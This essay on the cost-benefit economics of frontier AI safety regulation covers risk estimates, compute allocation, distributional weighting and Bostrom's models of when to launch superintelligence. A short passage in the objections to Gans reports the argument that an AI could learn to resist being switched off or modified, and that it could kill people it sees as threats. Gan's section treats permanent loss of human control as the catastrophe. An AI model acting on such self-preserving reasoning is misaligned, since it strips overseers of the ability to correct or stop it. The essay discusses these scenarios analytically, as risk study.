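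Jones wrote the paper before taking leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

### Gans's objections

Gans, an economist who attended the conference where discussion of AI risk centred on Jones's paper, reports that another economist, Judy Chevalier, inferred from society's spending on asteroid protection that the value of a life was more like $750,000. At that figure, removing a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $7,500 a person instead of $100,000.

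But spending is a poor guide to what people think a life is worth. Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths, or $1.2 million for each life saved. Americans might have been willing to pay much more, so that figure doesn't show how much they value a life. Similarly, low spending on asteroid defense might mean that useful measures are cheap, or that governments neglect the risk.

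Gans also argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from a superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that society isn't doing this because AI is too valuable. The first claim is a serious problem for Jones's estimate, which takes AI development as given and counts the cost of safety only as lost consumption. If safety requires delay, the cost also includes delayed growth and medical progress, a trade-off Jones examined in an earlier paper. The second claim is less persuasive, because in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms keep developing AGI even when it has a negative expected value for them. Society's failure to slow down therefore doesn't show that the benefits exceed the risks.

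Gans's other objection is to the usual explanation of why a superintelligent AI would kill people, which is that it would see humans as a threat to its existence. He thinks humans would have no reason to threaten something so economically valuable. This argument may be too hasty. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that an AI could learn that letting people switch it off or modify it is a poor way to achieve its goals. Developers modify and replace valuable models all the time, so the value of AI in general would not protect a particular system from being switched off or modified.

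Gans is more worried about people using powerful AI to do harm before any superintelligence exists. Jones's estimate already includes malicious use, so someone who agrees with Gans could still accept a similar estimate of total risk. They would probably want to spend the money on different safeguards.

### Catastrophe spending without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes. Many people reject the premise that it would be terrible if future generations never existed, and the argument does not depend on it. Shulman and Thornley think a government that acted on that premise would demand extreme sacrifices from living people and lose its voters' support.

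Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. Together, these give a risk of about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

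Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and argue that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
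4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it by 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even though the low VSL and the high discount rate both reduce its estimated benefits. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions the two authors consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

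The weakest step is the estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. That seems plausible, but it's a judgement that no data could confirm before the decision. The package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

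Their result also supports AI safety rules only indirectly. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and the AI part would cost at most $10 billion over the decade, mainly for research on safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion would be worth spending if it had even a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. This is a strong argument for funding research, but it has little bearing on a rule that delays frontier models. Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive living people of cures.

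The argument also shows why one country might do too little. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the global risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the cost-benefit test for the United States alone, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a developer should do more safety research and asks what it should give up to do so. Gan models a developer that uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, which builds stronger AI, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. The catastrophe Gan considers is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk builds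 up each month an AI model is in use, and part comes with each increase in capability. Safety research reduces both parts, so doing it early gives more protection.

If the extra computing power comes from customers, stronger models arrive on schedule and customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability. But the developer also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up when it ends.

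The cheaper choice therefore depends on how much of that released computing power customers can use. In the baseline, if customers can use more than 63.5 percent of all computing power once the research is complete, the extra computing power for safety should come from the customers' share. Below that threshold, some should also come from capability research. The threshold is sensitive to the starting shares. In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing is for purposes other than serving paying customers. If all of that counts as capability research, slowing the research is cheaper no matter how much computing power customers could use.

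Gan's main policy takes the computing power from customers, mostly early on, and they lose about two months' worth of service. The policy reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent or, with a lower starting probability, from 25 to 14 percent. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

Gan takes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and says that the baseline numbers are not estimates. His figure for how well safety research works comes from the same example. He chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that probability to 40 percent. He therefore assumes that safety research is very productive. The result for a 25 percent risk does not independently confirm the first, because Gan scaled the effect of the pause in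 proportion, and the policy roughly halves the accumulated hazard in both cases.

The model contains no prices. It can rank ways to increase safety by how much service customers lose, but it cannot show that the added safety is worth the cost or how much of that cost the developer's owners would bear.

### From an average person to a particular rule

Most of these calculations leave out differences between people. Jones models one average person who both pays for safety and benefits from it, Shulman and Thornley assume every American faces the same risk, and Gan combines all customers' services into one index. In the illustrative example, the average person gains $80 a year from the rule, but nobody in the country actually gains that amount.

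Showing that AI safety is worth spending on also doesn't justify a particular mandate. Jones ends by asking which policies would be appropriate, and suggests taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research. A government that accepted his estimate could choose that tax, annual audits, or a delay before release, and each would have a different effect on the risk per dollar of cost. The amount people would pay to avoid a catastrophe limits how much a rule should cost, but it isn't evidence that the rule would work.

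The choice of VSL matters too. The illustrative rule costs $10 billion a year in money and, after subtracting the 200 deaths it causes, prevents 1,800. A lower VSL shrinks the value of the deaths on both sides, and the rule breaks even at

$10 billion ÷ 1,800 ≈ $5.6 million

| VSL | Net gain or loss of the illustrative rule per year | Deaths it must prevent to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $750,000 | −$8.7 billion | 13,500 |
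| $5 million | −$1.0 billion | 2,200 |
| $7 million | +$2.6 billion | 1,630 |
| $10 million | +$8.0 billion | 1,200 |
| $11.8 million | +$11.2 billion | 1,050 |
| $16.5 million | +$19.7 billion | 810 |

The Department of Transportation's VSL range for 2021 was about $7 million to $16.5 million, with a main figure of $11.8 million. The illustrative rule passes at any value in that range but fails at the $750,000 inferred from asteroid spending. If the rule cut everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 instead of 2 in 100,000, it would prevent a net 800 deaths and need a VSL of $12.5 million to break even, so it would fail at the department's main figure.

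## Counting gains and losses group by group

In the illustrative example, the average gain is $80, but an owner loses $400 and a seriously ill person loses $1,800. Analysts can account for such differences in three ways. They can use distributional accounting, which reports a policy's gains and losses for each affected group as well as in total. They can apply distributional weights, which are multipliers that count a dollar for more when a poorer person gains or loses it. Or they can use a social welfare function, a formula that scores the whole distribution of well-being under a policy, to compare policies without a total in dollars.

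Distributional accounting mainly requires facts about who gains and who loses. Weights and social welfare functions also require a judgement about how much each person's gain or loss should count. Officials can make that judgement informally. Hemel, in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, calls weights "hard" if they are numbers and "soft" if the analyst estimates effects by income group and gives more emphasis to the poorer groups.

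### Reporting effects by group

*Circular A-4* (2023), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations, gave detailed instructions for distributional accounting. The government has since withdrawn them, but they are still a useful description of the method. An agency chooses the groups and works out how each would fare without the rule. It then estimates the benefits and costs for each group under the proposed rule and under alternative versions. Officials can see from these estimates whether a different design would avoid losses for a group that the proposed rule would leave worse off.

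The choice of groups can hide losses. In the illustrative country, half the people earn $50,000 or less and half earn $80,000 or more. In the lower half, the ill lose $1.8 billion and the other 49 million people gain $9.8 billion, for a net gain of $160 a person. In the upper half, the customers gain $4 billion and the owners lose the same amount. A table of these two income groups would show no losing group, even though 11 million people lose. OMB warned agencies about this problem. For a frontier AI rule, an analyst would learn more by dividing people by health and share ownership than by income alone.

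Taxes can add another row to the table. If the government taxed profits at 20 percent, each owner's $600 cost would fall to $480 and the government would lose $1.2 billion in revenue. Someone eventually bears that loss, but the analyst may not know which taxes will rise or which services will shrink.

The hardest part is usually working out who bears the costs. The example assumes that owners bear $6 billion and customers $4 billion. If developers instead passed the whole $10 billion on in higher prices, each customer would pay $250 for safety worth $200. The owners would gain instead of lose, and 41 million people would be worse off instead of 11 million.

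The cost could also reach people who never use a frontier model. If businesses that use AI raised their prices until the 49 million others paid the entire $10 billion, each of them would lose about $4, and 50 million people would be worse off. The total net gain is $8 billion in all three cases.

### Weighting money by income

The usual formula for a distributional weight is

w = (y ÷ reference income)^(−e)

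Here y is the income of the person or group, and a dollar has a weight of 1 at the reference income. The exponent e measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If e is 0, every dollar counts the same. If e is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If e is 1.4, it is worth about 38 percent as much to that person.

With e at 1.4 and a reference income of $50,000, the weights in the illustrative example are 0.14 for the owners, 0.52 for the customers, 1 for the ill and 1.37 for the others. The table applies these weights to money but values every life at the same $10 million.

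| Group | Weight | Money cost | Weighted money cost | Value of change in risk | Weighted net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners | 0.14 | $6.0 billion | $0.9 billion | +$2.0 billion | +$1.1 billion |
| Customers | 0.52 | $4.0 billion | $2.1 billion | +$8.0 billion | +$5.9 billion |
| Seriously ill | 1.00 | $0 | $0 | −$1.8 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| Others | 1.37 | $0 | $0 | +$9.8 billion | +$9.8 billion |
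| Total | | $10.0 billion | $2.9 billion | +$18.0 billion | +$15.1 billion |

The weights nearly double the illustrative rule's net gain, from $8 billion to about $15.1 billion, because most of the money comes from people with high incomes. They do not adjust for the loss to the seriously ill, because that loss is not monetary.

The weights also turn the owners from losers into gainers. Each owner's $600 now counts as $86, while the owner's safety still counts as $200. OMB told agencies not to weight lives because it assumed that willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate as the value of a dollar falls. Under that assumption, if a person with $50,000 would pay $200 for the cut in risk, a person with $40,000 would pay about $146, and multiplying $146 by 1.37 gives $200. An owner would pay about $1,390, which also comes to $200 after weighting. A uniform VSL therefore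 already includes the weights, and applying them to it would count them twice.

On that assumption, the owners would gain from the rule, since each would pay up to $1,390 for safety that costs $600. If they would pay much less, the positive figure in the table is misleading.

The next table shows how the total depends on e and on who pays the $10 billion. The reference income stays at $50,000.

| Who pays the $10 billion | People worse off before weighting | Net gain, e = 0 | e = 1 | e = 1.4 | e = 1.5 |
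| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners $6 billion, customers $4 billion | 11 million | $8.0 billion | $14.0 billion | $15.1 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Customers only | 41 million | $8.0 billion | $11.8 billion | $12.8 billion | $13.1 billion |
| People earning $40,000 | 50 million | $8.0 billion | $5.5 billion | $4.3 billion | $4.0 billion |

Once an analyst has decided to use weights, the total here depends much more on who bears the cost than on the exact value of e. Changing e from 1 to 1.5 moves the total by at most $1.5 billion, while shifting the cost from the original payers to people earning $40,000 lowers it by at least $8.5 billion.

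These choices could decide whether a less effective rule passes. Suppose the illustrative rule cut everyone's risk by only 1 in 100,000. It would fail the ordinary test with a net loss of $2 billion. With e at 1.4, it would pass by $5.1 billion if the owners and customers paid as before, but fail by $5.7 billion if people earning $40,000 paid.

The reference income matters too, because it determines how much a dollar counts compared with a life. The median income in the illustrative country is somewhere between $50,000 and $80,000. With a reference income of $80,000, the original rule's weighted gain is $12.3 billion instead of $15.1 billion. If people earning $40,000 pay all the money costs, the same change turns a gain of $4.3 billion into a loss of $8.4 billion. If an analyst weighted every gain and loss, the reference income would only rescale the total. Here it can turn a gain into a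 loss because the analyst weights money but not lives.

Counting people abroad could have an even larger effect. At a reference income of $50,000, a person with an income of $5,000 has a weight of about 25, so a small loss to each of many poor foreigners could outweigh everything in the table. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, however, US agencies should focus on US citizens and residents and report effects elsewhere separately. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, suggests that Americans would probably value a dollar of environmental benefit abroad at less than a dollar at home. But the amount Americans would pay doesn't settle how much a foreigner's loss should count.

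### Scoring whole distributions of well-being

Income weights are reliable only for small changes. Suppose a customer earning $80,000 loses $40,000. A weight based on the original income counts every dollar lost equally, even though each further dollar lost does more harm as the customer gets poorer. With e at 1.4, the whole loss is as bad as about $64,000 of small losses spread among people earning $80,000. A catastrophe would cause many losses of this kind.

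A social welfare function avoids this problem by comparing complete outcomes. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, one of its leading advocates, sets out the approach in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). It has three main steps:

1. Estimate each person's income, health and length of life under each policy.
2. Convert those facts into a number for that person's well-being.
3. Apply a formula to the list of numbers, and choose the policy with the highest score.

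A utilitarian formula adds up everyone's well-being. It already favours giving money to poorer people, because an extra dollar usually does them more good. Prioritarianism is the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is. A prioritarian formula therefore gives extra weight to gains in well-being for people who are worse off, beyond any adjustment for how much good a dollar does them.

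For example, suppose a person's well-being is the natural logarithm of their income divided by $1,000. An owner with an income of $200,000 has a well-being of 5.3, and a person with an income of $40,000 has 3.7. Moving $100 from the owner to the poorer person lowers the owner's well-being by 0.0005 units and raises the other person's by 0.0025. A utilitarian counts the gain as five times the loss. A prioritarian who weights each unit in inverse proportion to a person's well-being counts it as about 7.2 times the loss.

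The prioritarian result depends on the income at which well-being is assumed to be zero, here $1,000. If that income were $10,000, the prioritarian would count the gain as 10.8 times the loss, while the utilitarian figure would stay at five. The prioritarian result also depends on how strongly the formula favours the worse off, and no measurement of people's spending can settle that.

Critics of prioritarianism object that it can rank a smaller gain in well-being above a larger one. Its supporters accept this because they think a badly off person has a stronger claim to help. Its clear advantage for an AI safety rule is that it can count a person as badly off for reasons other than income. The seriously ill in the illustrative example have an ordinary income but may not have long to live, which an income weight does not reflect.

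### Official guidance in the United States and Britain

For two decades, federal agencies followed OMB's 2003 version of Circular A-4. In it, OMB asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately from total costs and benefits, and gives no formula for income weights. Hemel reported in 2022 that no administration had yet widely used hard or soft weights.

OMB proposed a major revision in April 2023. In *Circular A-4*, Hay and Xie (2023) compare it with the 2003 text. The final version followed in November and kept the recommendations on weights, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. This version used the formula above, with the US median income as the reference and e set to 1.4.

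The 2023 Circular allowed weights but did not require them. An agency could use the weighted total as its main estimate or as a supplement, but in either case it also had to publish the ordinary total and the net benefit to each group. OMB told agencies not to use the weighted total as their main estimate if it was less informative about people's welfare than the ordinary total, which could happen when an agency had poor information about who bore the costs and who received the benefits.

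This version lasted about 15 months. A deregulation order signed in January (White House, 2025) told OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. OMB did so in a memorandum dated February 12, 2025, and its list of memoranda through June 2026 contains no replacement, so the 2003 Circular appears to be in force. A federal agency writing an AI safety rule today could still publish a table of effects by group, but it would have no official value of e. Neither version applied to the state legislatures that wrote America's mandatory frontier AI rules.

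Britain still has official weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which British departments also use to assess regulations, calculates a group's weight by dividing the national median income by the group's and raising the result to the power of 1.3. This is the American formula with a slightly lower e. Analysts must first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children, and present weighted results next to unweighted ones. With the British value of e, the illustrative rule's net gain would be about $14.8 billion.

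HM Treasury accepts a brief description of a proposal's effects on different groups when those effects are small. When they are highly significant, or when redistribution is a goal of the proposal, analysts should estimate the effect on each group's welfare. The illustrative rule would probably need this fuller analysis, since it imposes 200 deaths a year on 1 percent of the population.

The Treasury is somewhat inconsistent about e. It uses 1.3 to compare richer and poorer people today, but its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting uses 1.0 to compare people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer. The standard British discount rate of 3.5 percent is 1.5 percent for impatience and risk, plus expected growth of 2 percent multiplied by an e of 1. With an e of 1.3, the rate would be 4.1 percent, and a benefit of £100 in 30 years would be worth about £30 today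 instead of £36.

The British Treasury discounts effects on life and health at only 1.5 percent, because an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. The American approach to weights also does not treat a person's life as worth less when that person has more money.

### Objections to income weights

Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, argues that the case for weights rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence. Even if an extra dollar matters less to a person as they grow richer, it may not matter less to a rich person than to a different, poorer one. He would also keep efficiency separate from fairness by having analysts report the unweighted total and describe who gains and loses, while elected officials decide how much the distribution matters.

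OMB replied to part of this argument by pointing out that adding up unweighted dollars also means choosing weights, all equal to 1. This seems right. Someone who doubts that people's gains are comparable has no better reason to count their dollars equally than to use an e of 1.4. Cordes's other concern is easier to meet, because both the 2023 Circular and the Green Book require analysts to show the unweighted total. In the illustrative example, an official who saw only the weighted figure of $15.1 billion would not know that nearly half of it came from the weights.

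A more practical objection is that agencies don't have the data. According to Hemel, carmakers seem to pass safety costs on to buyers roughly dollar for dollar, but a regulator can't assume the same of AI developers. Cordes suggests adapting the methods that the US Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office use to estimate who bears taxes. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agencies work with the National Science Foundation to produce model analyses for different types of regulation. Until one exists for AI, an agency could at least calculate its results under several assumptions about who bears the costs, as in the table above.

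Hemel mainly objects to agencies combining weights with one VSL for everyone. He studied a 2014 US rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. When he let the value of safety rise with income, following guidance from the Department of Transportation, poorer groups lost from the rule and richer groups gained. When he kept the cameras and their cost the same but gave every life the same dollar value, the result reversed.

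A uniform VSL can overstate what poorer people would pay for safety, as it did for the example customer with an income of $28,000. Hemel stresses that poorer people would pay less because they need the money more, not because they value life less than rich people do.

If an agency ignores this difference, weights can make the mistake worse. Suppose another version of the illustrative rule charged each person earning $40,000 a fee of $150 for the same cut in risk, and the money went to auditors earning $200,000. If willingness to pay is proportional to income and averages $200, each payer values the cut at only $111 and loses $39. But an agency that valued the cut at $200 and applied a weight of 1.37 to the $50 net gain would record a gain of $68 per payer, counting a transfer from poorer people to richer ones as a benefit to the poor.

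OMB's instruction to weight the fee but not the safety benefit avoids most of this error. The $150 fee would count as $205, so the analysis would correctly record a small loss. But it would still record a gain for any fee between $111 and $146, because OMB's method implicitly assumes these people would pay $146.

Unlike a car safety rule, which could require cameras only in expensive cars, a frontier AI rule that prevents a catastrophe protects rich and poor together. In the original example, the 49 million others pay nothing, so they gain whether their safety is worth $111 or $200 to them. Hemel's problem becomes serious only if the costs fall on them.

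Hemel concludes that agencies should keep counting all dollars equally and all lives equally. He admits that economic theory doesn't favour this combination, but thinks it makes practical sense given the information agencies have and the message people would take from unequal values for lives. The legal scholar David Weisbach also opposes weights but, as Hemel notes, would let the VSL vary with income. Under the proportional assumption used earlier, the illustrative rule would then have a net gain of $8.6 billion.

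Weisbach's reasons concern how government divides its work, and they add to the general argument that taxes redistribute more efficiently than regulations do. An AI regulator sees the effects of its own rules, but it knows little about how other agencies affect the same people's incomes, and it cannot change tax rates. If every agency applied weights separately, nobody would be responsible for the combined result.

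Using weights can also justify very expensive ways to save lives. With a weight of 0.14 on the owners' money, a rule that only the owners paid for would pass at a cost of up to about $70 million for each death prevented. If the government could instead tax the owners and prevent deaths elsewhere for $10 million each, it could save several times as many people with the same money. A supporter of weights can answer that the legislature may never pass such a tax, leaving a choice between the expensive rule and nothing. The illustrative rule passes without any weights, so it does not depend on that answer.

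## People who lose if AI progress is delayed

The strongest distributional argument against slowing AI down is that people who are old or ill now may die before AI can help them, as 200 people a year do in the illustrative example.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, makes the argument at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He still thinks AI could cause extinction. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if they care about how long and how well they will live.

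### Surgery and the 97 percent figure

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day and will probably be dead within months. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds it will add many years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

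His first model offers only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. It makes these assumptions:

1. People alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence.
2. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, and stays there. This gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
3. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.
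4. Every year of life counts equally.

If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy for any x below about 97 percent. This threshold depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. If it added one year, the threshold would be 2.4 percent.

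### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 percent of people die before it happens. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk falls to 19 percent. A starting risk of 5 percent is already below that level, so in the model, it is best to launch immediately, since another year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point.

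Bostrom then adds three complications. First, he applies a 3 percent discount rate to later years of life. This favours waiting, because most of the benefit of a successful launch is centuries away, while an early death would come much sooner. Second, he allows for a better quality of life after the launch, which favours launching sooner. Third, extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects a very long life. This favours caution, just as few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them.

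The table applies his formulas to a risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch in the 50% case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only length of life counts | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life is twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
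| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

The best delay also depends on the speed of safety research, and it is longest when that speed is intermediate. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and only length of life counts. If research reduces the risk by 1 percent a year, waiting achieves too little, and launching immediately is best in the model. If research reduces it by 90 percent a year, the work is soon done, so the best delay is only 1.7 years.

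### Why priority for the worse off shortens the delay

The best delay for a person depends on how long they have left to live. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and only length of life counts. A person with 10 years left would do best to wait about four months, while a person with 60 years left would do best to wait almost 13 years. If society consisted of equal numbers of both and counted their years equally, the best delay would be 4.2 years. If it counted the older people's years double, the best delay would fall to 2.4 years.

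Prioritarian weights, which count benefits to worse-off people more, also favor an earlier AI launch in Bostrom's argument. People who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. The old and the ill may also die before a launch becomes safer.

This assumes that the old count as worse off, which is debatable. One objection is that an 80-year-old has already had a long life, so a 20-year-old has the stronger claim. Bostrom replies with the case of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will each die at 30 without a treatment, when there is only enough for one of them. It seems wrong to favour the 10-year-old just for having lived less so far. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries this usually favours older people, since the young can expect decades of medical progress.

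The most serious challenge is the view that about 70 years is a full life and that further years add little. On this view, the old have little to gain from an early launch and the young could lose decades, so the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people associate old age with illness and loneliness, which the new treatments would relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show how they would compare their own extra years with a young person's risk of dying at 20.

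### A short pause before full deployment

Bostrom still favours a pause in many of his scenarios, but he would place it after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they deploy it widely. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once that system exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so he expects the risk to fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

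For example, suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready. In the first three months, research lowers the risk to 15 percent, while 0.6 percent of people die of other causes. Over the following year, the risk falls to 11 percent and another 2.5 percent of people die. A further year would lower the risk by only about half a point while another 2.5 percent died, so the best pause is about 15 months. In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause is often months or a few years. In many of them he would also speed up the earlier stage of development, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

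In another of his models, developers can learn from tests, and the best policy is to launch soon after good results and wait longer after bad ones, rather than pause for a fixed time. Nobody in the model knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they have reduced its risk by another 20 percent. Its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment. The tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

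This model gives some support to mandatory testing, provided the results can stop a release. Bostrom says a rule allowing deployment only after a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, though the standards would be hard to write. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development could move to less careful countries or to the military, officials could add paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the danger, or a temporary pause could become permanent. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It also covers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

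### Why longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, had already found that medical progress changes how much risk is worth taking. In its model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that might immediately kill everyone. If the AI doesn't kill everyone, consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. In some versions, the AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

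The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. The exponent e means the same thing as in distributional weights. When e is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone with twice the income.

| Value of e | Faster growth only | Infinite consumption only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

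If e is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because consumption can make people better off only up to a limit. The model sets no such limit on the benefit of longer lives. Jones says longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

Giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model. With a lower discount rate and an e of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. But this result holds only if waiting isn't an option. A ten-year delay would take up very little of a long future and might make the AI much safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until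 the risk stops falling.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added a six-month pause to a version of the model without medical progress. In this version, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The pause reduces that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. It is worthwhile only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. In the other cases tested, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of added safety.

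### Criticisms of Bostrom's argument

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom has left out most of what people care about. Häggström himself cares about future generations, and he thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent. And he suspects that readers will take away a case for speed, while the paper's disclaimers let Bostrom say he never endorsed it.

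In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he does not hold this view all things considered. He regards concern for existing people as one part of a more complete ethics and thinks that part is worth studying separately. He adds that governments already do far more for their current citizens than for possible people in the distant future.

That is a reasonable defence of the research, but a small change in the assumptions changes the results a lot. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and only length of life counts, the best delay for existing people is about eight months. If they would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 percent. Not everyone would agree to this. For example, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*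 opposes giving the risk of extinction extraordinary moral weight.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of extinction could instead be read as the expected fraction of people who die. His first model would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, which the model also justifies, seems even worse, because there might be no survivors to rebuild.

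Bostrom answers that the 97 percent figure was meant only to show when life expectancy rises, not what level of risk is acceptable. The later models add some of what the first one ignores. He also thinks that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery also gives everyone equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some people consider unfair in itself.

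These replies answer the charge that he recommends a 97 percent risk, but they only partly answer the objection, because launching at a high risk can also be optimal in the later models. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the optimal launch in the version that counts only length of life comes when the risk is still 32 percent. Jones points out that his own model has the same problem. It treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, though many people would consider extinction worse.

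The argument also relies on superintelligence greatly extending everyone's life. If success raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the best delay from a starting risk of 20 percent would be about 11 years instead of eight months. If only a tenth of people got the life-extending treatments and everyone else still had 40 years left, average remaining life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. Launching would then raise the average at any risk below 77 percent, but the nine in ten people without the treatments would lose from any risk at all.

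Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that this could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting 10 years would now. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so we can't tell from his results how much the possibility should affect the decision today.

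### How much the deaths among the ill would have to count

The illustrative rule prevents 2,000 deaths a year worth $20 billion and costs $10 billion in money. If each of the 200 deaths among the ill counts as much as k other deaths, the net gain is

$20 billion − $10 billion − (k × $2 billion)

The total turns negative only if k exceeds 5. About 20 of the people the rule saves each year are also seriously ill. If their lives get the same extra weight, the threshold rises to about 5.4.

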